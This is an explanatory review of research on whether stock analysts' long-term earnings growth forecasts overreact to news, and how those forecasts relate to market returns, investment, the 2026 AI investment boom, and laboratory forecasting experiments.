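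High-LTG stocks fell more than low-LTG stocks when the market fell, which is evidence against the view that investors accept low returns on them because they are safer. The return gap becomes statistically insignificant after adjusting for companies' profitability, or for the tendency of stocks that move little with the market to earn more than their risk seems to justify. Bordalo and colleagues reply that these adjustments don't necessarily measure risk. They also found a correlation of +0.23 between growth forecasts and the returns implied by analysts' target prices for the next year. If analysts had thought that high-LTG stocks warranted lower returns, the correlation should have been negative.

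### From good news to reversal

In a made-up example, a company's earnings normally grow by 10% a year, but a successful product lifts them by 30%. Some of the benefit will last, so the best growth forecast for the next four years is now 13% a year. The analyst instead raises LTG to 16% and takes three years to correct the mistake.

| | Before the news | After the news | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
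|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified forecast | 10% | 13% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 11% |
| Analyst's LTG | 10% | 16% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 11% |

(Each forecast covers the four years that follow it. The extra growth due to the product shrinks by 30% a year.)

If EPS was $1.00 at the time of the news, the analyst expects it to be $1.81 four years later, but it turns out to be $1.63. The error in forecast annual growth is −3 percentage points after a revision of +6, so the error-on-revision slope is −0.5. An investor who believed the forecast and valued the company by its earnings in four years' time would have paid about 11% too much. If the price returned to the justified level over three years, the investor's return would be about 3.5 points a year lower. The company's earnings would grow by almost 15% in the first year after the news, which would still be less than the analyst forecast.

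LTG eventually falls by five points, but only three of those points correct the analyst's mistake. The other two are justified because each new forecast covers a later period, in which less of the product's benefit remains. Falling LTG forecasts therefore do not by themselves show that the earlier ones were too high. Analysts later cut LTG even for companies in the high-LTG group that had beaten their annual earnings forecasts, and those cuts could be either corrections of an error or good forecasting.

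Bordalo and colleagues therefore estimated the slope of forecast errors on earlier changes in LTG:

| Change in LTG over the past | Error over 3 years | Error over 4 years | Error over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| 2 years | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| 3 years | −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

If analysts have raised a company's LTG by 10 points over three years, its growth over the next four years will fall short of the new forecast by about 2.8 points a year more than if they had left LTG unchanged. All the estimates are negative, but the first is indistinguishable from zero and the second is only about two standard errors below it. The regressions compare companies within the same year, so they leave out waves of optimism about the whole stock market.

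These changes in LTG differ from the revisions defined at the start because the two forecasts cover different periods. Four-year forecasts made three years apart have only one year in common. The test of rationality is still valid, since analysts know how much they have changed LTG. But a negative slope shows overreaction to several years of accumulated news, some of it about years that have already passed.

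The slopes also get steeper toward the right of the table, most clearly for one-year changes. All three columns use the same forecast and differ only in the period used to judge it, so the steeper slopes don't show that overreaction increases with the horizon. The top row suggests that analysts' response to the past year's news was about right for growth over three years but too strong for growth over five. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that high-LTG companies lived up to their forecasts at first. The differences in the other rows are too small to mean much.

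Bordalo and colleagues used consensus forecasts, so scattered information cannot explain the negative slopes, though random noise might account for part of them.

Bordalo and colleagues argue that good news brings rare, spectacular successes to mind. The high-LTG group did contain more companies that went on to grow by over 40% a year, but analysts expected far too many of them. The researchers fitted a model of this to data on earnings and forecasts, without using stock returns. In the model, analysts respond to news about a company's underlying earning power about twice as strongly as they should. The model implies returns of 14.0% for low-LTG stocks and 5.4% for high-LTG stocks, which accounts for 8.6 points of the actual 12-point gap.

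### Evidence that analysts underreact more at longer horizons

By contrast, Raedy, Shane and Yang (2006), in *Horizon-Dependent Underreaction in Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, found that analysts underreacted to earnings surprises and other earnings news, and did so more at longer horizons.

They explain it by analysts' reluctance to reverse themselves. Suppose good news justifies raising an earnings forecast by 10 cents. If the analyst raises it by the full amount and bad news follows, she may have to lower it again, which hurts her reputation more than a second change in the same direction would. So she raises it by only 6 cents and waits. The further away the result, the more time there is for contrary news, and the more cautious she should be.

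Amir and Ganzach (1998), in *Overreaction and underreaction in analysts' forecasts*, found a similar increase within a single year. Their error-on-revision slope was +0.32 one month before the earnings announcement and +1.28 ten months before it. The underreaction at ten months came from downward revisions, after which the slope was +2.75. After upward revisions it was −0.77, which suggests overreaction. They also used consensus forecasts, so information scattered among analysts may account for some of the positive slopes.

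"Horizon" refers to a shorter period in these studies. The longest horizon in Amir and Ganzach's regressions is ten months, and few analysts publish an explicit earnings forecast even three years ahead, whereas an LTG forecast covers three to five years. Both patterns also appear in the same data. Bordalo and colleagues found some underreaction too, in forecasts of the level of EPS one or two years ahead.

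The two errors can occur together. Suppose a company earns $1.00, and the best forecast is $1.20 next year followed by growth of 8% a year. An analyst who forecasts $1.15 and then growth of 15% a year is 5 cents too low for next year but 24 cents too high for the fourth year. Researchers would find underreaction in the analyst's forecast of next year's earnings and overreaction in the LTG forecast.

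Whether analysts appear to overreact also depends on the starting point from which their forecasts are measured. De Bondt and Thaler found that forecasts only one or two years ahead were too extreme, whereas Raedy and colleagues found underreaction at those horizons. But De Bondt and Thaler measured forecasts relative to last year's earnings, not the previous forecast. Amir and Ganzach argue that analysts stay closer to a previous forecast than to a past result because they have publicly committed themselves to the forecast. Analysts may therefore depart too far from last year's earnings while still changing their own forecasts too slowly. Halperin and Mazlish found the same mixture of over-extremity and underreaction in economic forecasts for the current year.

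It is still unclear why underreaction should increase over the first year or so and then turn into overreaction. Raedy and colleagues' theory doesn't predict this shift. If analysts feared reversals above all, they should be most cautious about LTG, yet they regularly raise it for successful companies and lower it again soon afterwards. Perhaps these reversals do them little harm because so few people keep track.

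### Optimism that pays

Analysts may also publish LTG forecasts that they don't believe. Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann (2008), in *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?*, report that earnings forecasts are too high on average, and more so at longer horizons. They suggest that optimism may give analysts better access to companies' private information, but make their forecasts somewhat less accurate. Analysts could most readily accept that loss of accuracy in forecasts that nobody is likely to check.

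Equal optimism about every company would not explain the LTG results, because it would leave the error-on-revision slope unchanged and make high- and low-LTG companies fall short of their forecasts by the same amount. In Chan and colleagues' figures, the median forecast exceeded the median five-year outcome by 4.0 points in the lowest group and by 12.9 in the highest. General optimism does help explain why low-LTG companies also grew more slowly than forecast, which Bordalo and colleagues could not fit into their model. If analysts had only overreacted, these companies should have grown faster than forecast, but general optimism could easily have hidden some excessive pessimism about them.

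Optimism that varies with a company's value as a client of the analyst's bank is harder to rule out. High-LTG companies had been listed for about seven years on average, compared with 27 for low-LTG companies, and a young company in fashion may be a more valuable client. If analysts inflate their forecasts for companies only while they are in fashion, LTG will rise after good results and fall back later, and the slope will be negative even if every analyst privately has the right forecast.

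Even if analysts inflated their forecasts to flatter companies, the returns on high-LTG stocks imply that investors believed them. If investors had corrected for the flattery, these stocks would not have been overpriced, and ordinary earnings announcements would not have disappointed anyone. Investors were too optimistic about these companies whether they formed that view themselves or took it from analysts. Analysts' incentives do make the size of the bias uncertain, because a slope of −0.28 in published forecasts may overstate or understate the error in the beliefs behind stock prices.

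## Long-term growth expectations for the whole stock market, 2020 to 2026

Analysts can misjudge individual companies without making the whole stock market too expensive, because too much optimism about some companies may offset too much pessimism about others. The company-level regressions left out waves of optimism about the whole market. To look for them, Bordalo and colleagues combined the LTG forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, into a single figure. They circulated a first version in 2020 and published the final one in 2024.

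For every month from December 1981, they took the median LTG forecast for each company and weighted it by the company's share of total market value:

market LTG = sum of (company's share of market value × company's LTG).

A company that makes up 5% of the market and has an LTG of 20% contributes one percentage point to the market's LTG index. The index averaged about 12% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Brokers' wish to please clients probably distorts the index less than it distorts forecasts for small, fashionable companies. Nearly all brokers cover the S&P 500 companies, whatever business they do with them. In December 2018 the median S&P 500 company had 19 analysts, compared with four for the median company outside the S&P 500.

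### What happened after high forecasts

Bordalo and colleagues found that when LTG was one standard deviation higher, the stock market's return over the next five years was on average 0.43 standard deviations lower. LTG alone accounted for 25% of the variation in five-year returns, while analysts' forecasts of earnings growth over the next year accounted for only 3%.

One-year forecasts do so poorly because they mostly follow temporary swings in current earnings. If a company's earnings drop from $10 to $5 a share in a recession, an analyst who forecasts 100% growth for the next year may just expect earnings to return to $10. For this reason, one-year forecasts peaked in 2009, just after the financial crisis, while LTG did not.

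Low returns suggest that stocks had been overpriced, but they don't show that the growth forecasts were wrong. To test the forecasts, Bordalo and colleagues regressed the error in LTG over the next five years on the change in LTG over the past year (slope b₁) and on LTG a year ago (slope b₂).

They found b₁ = −0.84, more than five standard errors below zero, and b₂ = −0.22, not statistically distinguishable from zero. So after analysts raised their forecasts, growth tended to fall short of them. The slopes are measured in standard deviations, so −0.84 does not mean that 84% of a typical revision was unwarranted.

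The same two variables predicted returns, and this time both were significant. A typical one-year rise in LTG, about one percentage point, was followed by a market return about 12% lower over the next five years. LTG tended to rise after several years of strong earnings growth, as one would expect if analysts were overreacting to good news.

A negative slope is a strong result for a consensus forecast, which tends to adjust slowly when information is scattered among analysts. Either individual analysts must overreact enough to outweigh this, or they must be reacting to much the same news. Random errors in measuring LTG could also produce a negative slope, but Bordalo and colleagues still found one when they used only the part of each revision predicted by past earnings growth.

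The two most dramatic episodes in the data, around 2000 and 2008, broadly fit this account. Iachan and Riva (2024) built a similar index in *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*. It rose for about a decade, peaked just before the dot-com crash of 2000, and then fell quickly until about 2005. Stock prices were also very high relative to dividends in 1999 and 2000, and the returns that followed were poor. In 2008, LTG and prices both fell sharply, and high returns followed.

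The 2008 crisis is more ambiguous because frightened investors may have demanded a higher return for holding stocks. This would have lowered prices and raised later returns even if growth forecasts had been accurate.

### Effects on investment and the wider economy

If investors share analysts' excessive optimism, companies may raise money more easily and build too much. *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examines this.

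They began with a puzzle Robert Shiller described in 1981: stock prices vary far more than companies' later dividends or earnings seem to justify. They calculated what the S&P 500 would be worth if investors believed the analysts. They used earnings forecasts for the first two years, LTG until about the tenth year and constant growth after that, with a constant required return of 8.75% a year. One-year changes in this calculated price had a standard deviation of 15.3%, almost the same as the 15.7% for actual prices. When they instead used the earnings companies later reported, the standard deviation was only 0.7%.

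The close match depends on how long investors expect high growth to last. In this calculation, one extra point of LTG raises the price by 7 or 8%. If the extra growth ended after the fifth year, the longest period LTG is meant to cover, the price would rise by about 3%. Bordalo and colleagues report nearly identical results when they let LTG fade at the pace seen in actual earnings, but they had no forecasts for those later years to check this assumption against.

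They then tracked the economy after changes in LTG, controlling for three years of past investment, interest rates, inflation and stock returns. After LTG had risen by one standard deviation more than usual over a year, business investment relative to existing capital grew about 3 percentage points faster three quarters later, but about 2.6 points more slowly two years later. The extra yield on riskier corporate bonds fell slightly at first, which suggests that lenders shared the optimism, and then rose by about 0.2 points after a year and a half.

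Bordalo and colleagues attribute the later fall in investment to disappointed expectations. They predicted the forecast error from LTG alone, and when they added this predicted error to the regression, it accounted for the whole decline. But an error predicted this way is just LTG on a different scale. The regression therefore shows that investment falls after LTG has been high, which could happen for reasons other than disappointment.

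Comparisons of companies within the same period showed a similar pattern. Companies whose LTG had risen invested more at first, and those with unusually high LTG later reduced investment. This makes it less likely that a few economy-wide shocks explain the result.

GDP, consumption, employment and wages also grew faster in the first year after a rise in LTG and more slowly later. Past changes in LTG helped to predict these variables, but the reverse was almost never true. This is evidence that LTG moves first, but analysts might just be quick to notice a recovery that would have happened anyway. Bordalo and colleagues accept that they cannot prove optimism causes investment cycles. Halperin and Mazlish found across many countries that short-term expectations predicted busts better than long-term ones.

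### Whether analysts copy share prices

An analyst who sees an expensive stock might assume that investors expect rapid growth, and raise the LTG forecast to match. If the stock is expensive because investors are willing to accept a low return, the forecast will be too high and the return will be low. Analysts' mistakes would then predict returns without having caused the high price, and the error test can't rule this out.

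Bordalo and colleagues therefore added other variables to the regression of five-year returns on LTG. These are some of their results:

| Variable added | Slope on LTG | Variation explained by both | Variation explained by the added variable alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 25% | |
| Price–dividend ratio | −0.24 | 52% | 48% |
| Price–earnings ratio | −0.47 | 28% | 7% |
| One-year earnings growth forecast | −0.49 | 26% | 3% |
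| One-year inflation forecast | −0.51 | 40% | 15% |
| Past dividend growth | −0.35 | 59% | 48% |

The slope on LTG stayed negative and statistically significant in every case, and adding three standard measures of the return that investors require did not change that. If LTG merely repeated the information in prices, adding the price ratios should have brought its slope to about zero. But adding LTG to the price–dividend ratio raised the share of variation explained only from 48% to 52%.

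They also found that past earnings growth helped to explain analysts' forecast revisions even after controlling for the stock market's return over the previous year, which itself had no reliable effect. This regression used only 76 quarterly observations because it also included a survey of chief financial officers. In Iachan and Riva's data, LTG fell for about nine years in the 1980s while stocks became more expensive relative to earnings, which is some further evidence that analysts were not copying prices.

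Prices also affect the index through its weights. Suppose two companies have equal value and LTG forecasts of 10% and 30%, so the index is 20%. If the second company's price doubles, the index rises to 23.3% even though no analyst has changed a forecast. Weighting companies by forecast earnings avoids most of this problem. Bordalo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between an index weighted that way and their own, so the choice of weights probably matters little over the whole sample.

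Iachan and Riva's independent test is less favorable. Over the same years, they also found that high LTG preceded low returns. But LTG no longer predicted returns when they controlled for Shiller's cyclically adjusted price–earnings ratio, which divides prices by average earnings over the previous ten years. With data up to 2022, adding this control changed LTG's slope for five-year returns from −0.45 to +0.02. Bordalo and colleagues controlled for the ordinary price–earnings ratio, which is less informative because it jumps whenever earnings briefly collapse.

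Bordalo and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Stock prices reflect all of investors' beliefs, whereas LTG measures only some of them, and imperfectly, so a good measure of prices could crowd out LTG even if mistaken beliefs were driving the market. Iachan and Riva reply that LTG accounts for less than half of the variation in Shiller's ratio, so the ratio must also reflect something else. That seems right, but the rest of the variation could come from beliefs that LTG misses.

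LTG therefore appears to add little to Shiller's ratio for predicting the market. Iachan and Riva also tested predictions that used only the data available at the time. These had some success at short horizons, but there was no strong evidence that they improved on the ratio. Iachan and Riva did not test whether LTG predicts errors in earnings forecasts, so their results don't undermine the more direct evidence of overreaction.

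### Short-term growth, inflation and past dividends

Ricardo De la O and Sean Myers also argue that mistaken expectations move stock prices, but in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations* (2021) they found that short-term expectations mattered more than long-term ones. Expected growth in dividends and earnings accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the price–dividend ratio and 63% of the variation in the price–earnings ratio.

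De la O and Myers (2024), in *Which Subjective Expectations Explain Asset Prices?*, found that errors in forecasts of short-term earnings growth and long-term inflation explained stock prices and returns, while errors in long-term earnings growth forecasts did not. Inflation matters because investors care about what profits will buy. If they expect profits to grow by 8% a year and inflation to be 5%, they expect real growth of about 3%. If profits do grow by 8% but inflation is only 3%, real growth is about 5%, and stocks were too cheap.

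Bordalo and colleagues replied that one-year growth forecasts barely predicted returns, and did not predict them at all once they controlled for LTG. They suspected that the inflation result came largely from one episode in the 1980s, when people still expected high inflation after the 1970s but inflation fell and stocks did well. They also objected that De la O and Myers had treated LTG as a forecast for years three to five alone, when it covers growth from the present onwards. Under their definition, high stock prices preceded negative errors in LTG, but the p-value was 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

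The first reply is convincing about returns. One-year forecasts and the price–earnings ratio can be linked without any mistake, since a temporary fall in earnings raises both. The reply about inflation is weaker. In the table above, adding inflation forecasts raised the variation explained from 25% to 40%, so they contain useful information that LTG does not. Those forecasts also covered only one year ahead, so the regression did not directly test the claim about long-term inflation.

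The two sides may partly be measuring the same optimism, because analysts in the 2023 study were too optimistic about both the near and the more distant future when LTG was high. When LTG was one standard deviation higher, actual growth relative to forecasts was about 10 percentage points lower over the next year and about 3.7 points a year lower over five years.

Stefan Nagel and Zhengyang Xu proposed a simpler explanation, in which investors who have seen dividends grow quickly expect this to continue and are later disappointed. Past dividend growth predicted returns better than LTG did, accounting for 48% of the variation on its own. Bordalo and colleagues reply that LTG still helped predict returns when they included both, and that Nagel and Xu did not show that past dividend growth led to forecast errors. Fast dividend growth might instead make investors feel richer and more willing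 to take risks.

The disagreement is fairly narrow, because expecting too much after a run of good dividends is a kind of overreaction. LTG can also reflect news that has not yet affected dividends, such as a new technology.

### Few independent periods

The return regression used 409 monthly observations, but the effective sample is much smaller because the five-year returns overlap. Returns measured from March and April 2000, for example, share 59 of their 60 months. Only seven non-overlapping five-year periods fit between the end of 1981 and the end of 2020, and two of the most informative include the dot-com crash and the recovery from the financial crisis.

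Bordalo and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for the overlap and checked the results with simulations. Such adjustments can be unreliable when there are so few separate periods. Iachan and Riva's slope for three-year returns, without controls, was −0.47 and clearly significant in data up to 2015, but −0.37 and no longer significant in data up to 2022.

Bordalo and colleagues also tested the link between predicted errors and returns for individual companies. It held when they left out 1998–2002 and 2007–2009, so a few unusual years are less likely to explain the company results. But company regressions cannot provide more examples of market-wide optimism.

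### The AI investment boom

The boom in AI investment has brought another large rise in long-term forecasts. *Earnings-Led Meltup* (2026), from the market newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, put expected long-term earnings growth for the S&P 500 at 20.2% a year in early May 2026, already above the peak in 2000. Six weeks later, the same newsletter's *US MARKET CALL* (2026) put it at 23.1%. By comparison with this rise of almost three percentage points, the index that Bordalo and colleagues built typically changed by about one point over a whole year.

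Earnings growing at 23.1% a year would almost triple in five years. The forecast for the technology sector was 38.0% a year, which would multiply earnings by five over the same period.

These figures depend a good deal on the source. In October 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported forecast earnings growth of only 10% a year over the next three to five years, based on Bloomberg's data and also weighted by market value. This was still well above the roughly 7% a year that earnings had grown since the 1950s. The two series may include different forecasts, so the difference between 10% and 23.1% does not reliably measure how much analysts changed their minds.

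Changes in companies' market weights may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-May 2026 technology accounted for 85% of the S&P 500's return for the year, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone made up 9% of the index's value. If analysts expect technology companies to grow 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest, every five-point increase in technology's share of the market adds one percentage point to a value-weighted index of expected growth.

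What makes 2026 unusual is that stocks were cheaper relative to expected earnings than in 2000, even though analysts expected faster growth:

| | Peak in 2000 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term growth forecast, S&P 500 | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Long-term growth forecast, technology | 28.7% | 38.0% |
| Price relative to expected earnings, S&P 500 | 25.0 | 20.4 |
| Price relative to expected earnings, technology | 55.0 | 23.0 |

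(The expected earnings in the lower two rows are those for roughly the next year. All figures are from Yardeni QuickTakes.)

One explanation is that investors don't fully believe the long-term forecasts. If so, a high LTG is a weaker sign of overpriced stocks than it was in 2000. Another explanation is that near-term earnings are inflated. Yardeni QuickTakes reports that gains on investments in AI companies made up 58% of Alphabet's net profit in the first quarter and 52% of Amazon's, and raises the concern that AI companies are boosting one another's earnings through circular financing. The S&P 500 would be as expensive as in 2000 if expected earnings were overstated by a little over a fifth.

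The previous rise in LTG is a reason not to use it as a timing signal. In Yardeni's series, the forecast rose higher during the pandemic than in early May 2026. The S&P 500 ended 2021 at about 4,770 and was above 7,600 in early June 2026, a gain of about 60% before dividends. An investor who sold in response to the pandemic forecasts would so far have missed a large gain, although 2026 prices may themselves be too high.

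Over shorter horizons, analysts seem to have expected too little from the boom. Goldman Sachs (2026) found that analysts had underestimated the largest technology companies' capital spending in each of the previous three years. For 2026, analysts expected $754 billion, 83% more than in 2025. Their earnings forecasts also kept rising. In June the forecast for S&P 500 earnings in 2027 was about $399 a share. By December it was $427.70, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026), although the two figures come from different sources. Year-ahead forecasts have also often proved too high.

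Good results in the first few years would not show that the five-year forecasts were reasonable. In Chan and colleagues' data, the companies with the highest LTG also came fairly close to their forecasts in the first year, but fell far short over five years.

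## Experiments with known processes and the explanations they favour, 2017 to 2026

An experimenter can avoid much of the guesswork in interpreting surveys and market prices by showing people only a computer-generated series. Afrouzi and colleagues began such experiments in February 2017 and published the results in 2023.

### One period ahead

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 207 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant forecast a series with a long-run mean of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. The researchers randomly set the persistence of each person's series to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and told participants only that the series was a "stable random process".

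Participants first saw 40 past values on a chart. Then, in each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two values and saw the actual value of the first. A perfect forecast earned 100 points, a miss of 20 or more earned nothing, and 600 points were worth a dollar. A rational forecaster could expect about 2,800 points, while the average participant got about 2,000.

These are the slopes of people's one-period forecasts on the latest value:

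| True persistence | Implied persistence | Excess | Multiple of the justified response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.0 |

In the top row, persistence is 0, so the right forecast is always zero, yet people forecast about 18 more after a value of 40 than after a value of zero. Overreaction shrinks as persistence rises, both in absolute terms and as a multiple.

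Overreaction seems to vanish at a persistence of 1, but this is partly because of how it is measured. In the *Internet Appendix* to the published paper, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues regress forecasts on the last five values instead of only the latest. At a persistence of 1, people's forecasts responded by 1.16 to the latest value and by −0.19 to the one before. They expected the latest move to continue slightly, so after a jump of 10 they raised their forecast by 11.6, when the correct increase was 10.

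The pattern was different at a persistence of 0, where forecasts responded by 0.45 to the latest value and by 0.03, 0.00, 0.09 and 0.07 to the four before it. If people had simply been averaging recent values to estimate what was normal, the earlier values should have counted nearly as much as the latest.

Lack of data doesn't explain the results, because a standard statistical estimate from the values on the screen comes close to the true persistence. People's forecasts also didn't get much closer to that benchmark over the 40 rounds. To test whether people suspected a more complicated structure, with trends or sudden shifts, the researchers recruited 204 undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT to forecast series with a persistence of 0.2 or 0.6. They told 110 of the students the type of process and that its parameters were fixed, but not the parameter values.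 At a true persistence of 0.2, the persistence implied by the forecasts was 0.65 for these students and 0.56 for the rest. At 0.6, it was 0.88 and 0.86. Knowing the type of process did not help. The informed students did slightly worse, but the differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In a later experiment, Afrouzi and colleagues had each participant make 40 rounds of forecasts at a higher rate of pay and 40 at a lower one. They also found no reliable difference in overreaction or scores between the two rates.

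The link between low persistence and overreaction also appears outside the laboratory, though less clearly. In American surveys of professional forecasters, the error-on-revision slope is more negative for less persistent series. Analysts mostly underreact when forecasting company sales, but Afrouzi and colleagues found that the slope is lower, and sometimes negative, for companies whose sales growth is less persistent.

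The researchers also looked at stocks that are cheap relative to the company's book value, which is its net worth according to its accounts. Such stocks tend to do well afterwards, perhaps because investors overreacted to earlier bad news. Between 1980 and 2019, an increase of one in the ratio of book value to market value was associated with a return about 18 percentage points higher over the next year for a company whose sales growth had no persistence, and about 10 points higher at a persistence of 0.5. This is consistent with investors overreacting more to temporary changes in sales, but there are other explanations for the returns on cheap stocks. The researchers also typically had only 18 years of data to estimate a company's persistence.

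### A mistaken idea of what is normal

Any forecast of a series that returns to its mean combines two things, the latest value and the mean. The rational forecaster gives the latest value a weight of ρ^h and the long-run mean the rest, 1 − ρ^h. Afrouzi and colleagues assume that people know ρ but are unsure of the mean. The latest value is on top of their mind, so they start by supposing that the mean is somewhere near it. They then correct this guess by looking at older values, but that takes effort and they stop too early. If a share w of the latest deviation is still left in their estimate of the mean, they will forecast

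ρ^h · x(t) + (1 − ρ^h) · w · x(t).

The first term is the rational forecast when the true mean is zero, and the second is the overreaction. If ρ is 1, the second term disappears because the series has no mean to misjudge. The overreaction grows as ρ^h falls, which happens when the series is less persistent or the forecast date is further away. The same mistake therefore produces both findings. It also implies that a two-period forecast of a series with a persistence of 0.6 should respond to the latest value about as much as a one-period forecast of a series with a persistence of 0.36.

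Dividing each excess in the table above by 1 − ρ gives rough values for w of 0.45, 0.53, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.55 for persistences from 0 to 0.8. These are close enough that nearly all the one-period results could be described by saying that people add about half of the latest deviation to their estimate of the normal level.

In the full model w is not constant, because people choose how much effort to make. The mean matters more for a distant forecast, so they should study the older values harder and reduce w. The formula is

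w = [k / (1 − ρ^h)²]^(1/(1+γ)), with a maximum of 1,

where k is larger when effort costs more, and γ measures how steeply the cost rises as people try to be more precise. If γ is 1, the extra effort at long horizons exactly cancels the greater importance of the mean, and the excess in points is the same at every horizon (as long as w stays below its maximum). Below 1, it shrinks with the horizon. The model only predicts more overreaction at longer horizons if precision gets expensive quickly, so the prediction does not follow from the psychology alone. The researchers set γ to 2 in their main estimates. When they let the data choose, they got about 10, at which w barely changes.

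### Three mistakes with the same one-period forecast

One-period forecasts cannot show which mistake people are making. If a series with a persistence of 0.6 has been at its mean and receives a shock of 10, the rational forecast for the next period is 6. People who forecast 7.6 could be making any of three mistakes. They might know the persistence but raise their estimate of the long-run mean by 40% of the shock. They might know the mean but think the persistence is 0.76. Or they might know both but exaggerate the news by 27%, as in the basic version of diagnostic expectations, a theory that Bordalo and colleagues have used to explain analysts' growth forecasts. Carla, Ben and Ana made these same three mistakes, but their forecasts differed from the first period on.

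| | 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational forecast | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Excess if the long-run mean is wrong | 1.6 points | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Excess if the persistence is wrong | 1.6 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Excess if the news is exaggerated | 1.6 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |

In points, only the first mistake makes overreaction grow all the way to ten periods. Here are the same forecasts as multiples of the rational one:

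| | 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean wrong | 1.3 | 5.7 | 67 |
| Persistence wrong | 1.3 | 3.3 | 11 |
| News exaggerated | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

By this measure, the first two mistakes both get steadily worse at longer horizons, as they did for Carla and Ben. The error-on-revision slope depends on the multiple, so a researcher who finds that the slope gets more negative at longer horizons can reject simple exaggeration of news but can't easily choose between the other two mistakes.

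### Five and ten periods ahead

Distinguishing between these explanations requires long-range forecasts of a series whose persistence is known, which Afrouzi and colleagues collected in two further experiments. In June 2017, 128 people forecast one and five periods ahead, and in March 2021 another 184 forecast one and ten periods ahead. Overreaction was stronger at longer horizons, a result Afrouzi and colleagues list among the three main findings of the published paper. The persistence per period implied by the forecasts exceeded the true persistence by more at five periods than at one, and by still more at ten.

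For a series with a persistence of 0.6, the justified response at ten periods is 0.006, which is practically zero. The long-run-mean model therefore predicts that a ten-period forecast of this series will look like a one-period forecast of a series with no persistence, which had a slope of 0.45 in the first experiment. That slope implies a persistence of 0.92 per period. If people had instead believed that the persistence was 0.85, as their one-period forecasts suggest, their ten-period forecasts would have had a slope of 0.85¹⁰, or 0.20.

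The two explanations' predictions differ more for a series with no persistence. If people believed its persistence was 0.45, the latest value would barely change their ten-period-ahead forecast, since 0.45¹⁰ is about 0.0003. In the long-run-mean model, the slope is 0.45 at every horizon.

The researchers fitted each model to the one-period forecasts and then used it, without further adjustment, to predict the longer ones. Afrouzi and colleagues report the mean squared gap between the implied persistence in each model and in the data:

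| | 1 period | 2 periods | 5 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean swayed by the latest value | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Diagnostic expectations | 0.069 | 0.115 | 0.177 | 0.299 |
| Slow updating | 0.117 | 0.140 | 0.197 | 0.307 |
| Learning that discounts old data | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.022 |

The match in the first row is very good for forecasts that the researchers did not use to fit the model. The per-period scale makes it look slightly closer than it is, because at ten periods implied persistences of 0.90 and 0.94 look similar but correspond to slopes of 0.35 and 0.54. Both slopes are still far above the justified slope of 0.006.

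In the model in the bottom row, people keep re-estimating the mean and persistence of the series, giving older values less and less weight. It was the only rival model whose predictions improved at longer horizons, and the only one in which people can be wrong about the long-run mean.

The table doesn't include a model in which people misjudge only the persistence of the process. But the researchers compared the same participants' one- and ten-period forecasts and found that no single value of persistence could fit both. They accept that people may also misjudge persistence, but claim that this mistake alone cannot explain the forecasts.

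All of these models describe average responses much better than individual ones, and much of what people did in these experiments was unsystematic. Among the simpler models, even the best explained less than half of the variation in one-period forecasts, and the rational forecast did only slightly worse.

### Taking people's minds off the latest value

If the latest value causes trouble because it is on top of people's minds, drawing their attention elsewhere should help. In one version of the experiment, Afrouzi and colleagues drew a red line across the chart at zero, the true mean. In another, participants had to click on the value from ten periods ago before they could enter a forecast. The researchers then regressed forecast errors on the latest value, so that a slope further below zero means more overreaction:

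| | Slope for one-period errors | Slope for two-period errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chart | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Red line at zero | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Click on an older value | −0.07 | −0.24 |

Both changes reduced one-period overreaction by about two-thirds. At two periods, the red line worked equally well, but clicking helped less and its effect was statistically uncertain in this regression. Clicking on an old value gives people no new information, so its effect on the one-period forecasts is good evidence that attention matters.

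The published paper includes a more direct test, with less favourable results for the model. Afrouzi and colleagues told some participants that the long-run mean was zero. If a mistaken idea of the mean were the only problem, these participants should have stopped overreacting, but the slope only went from −0.33 to −0.22, a barely significant improvement. The improvement was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between participants.

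People went on forecasting as if the mean had moved even after they had been told where it was. The researchers' view is roughly that people knew the mean but did not use it. They draw on research on working memory, which suggests that people can attend to only a few items at a time, even when everything is in front of them. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it implies that "misjudging the long-run mean" is a good summary of people's forecasts and not necessarily a belief they would state if asked.

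### Exaggerating the news

Diagnostic expectations did badly in the horizon table for a simple reason. The theory starts from representativeness, people's tendency to judge an outcome likely if it has recently become more likely. In the basic version,

forecast = rational forecast + θ · (rational forecast − last period's rational forecast),

where θ measures the exaggeration. Economists say that such beliefs have a "kernel of truth", because they exaggerate a change that really occurred. If a series has no persistence, the latest value doesn't change the rational forecast, so there is nothing to exaggerate. At ten periods the same is very nearly true of a series with a persistence of 0.6.

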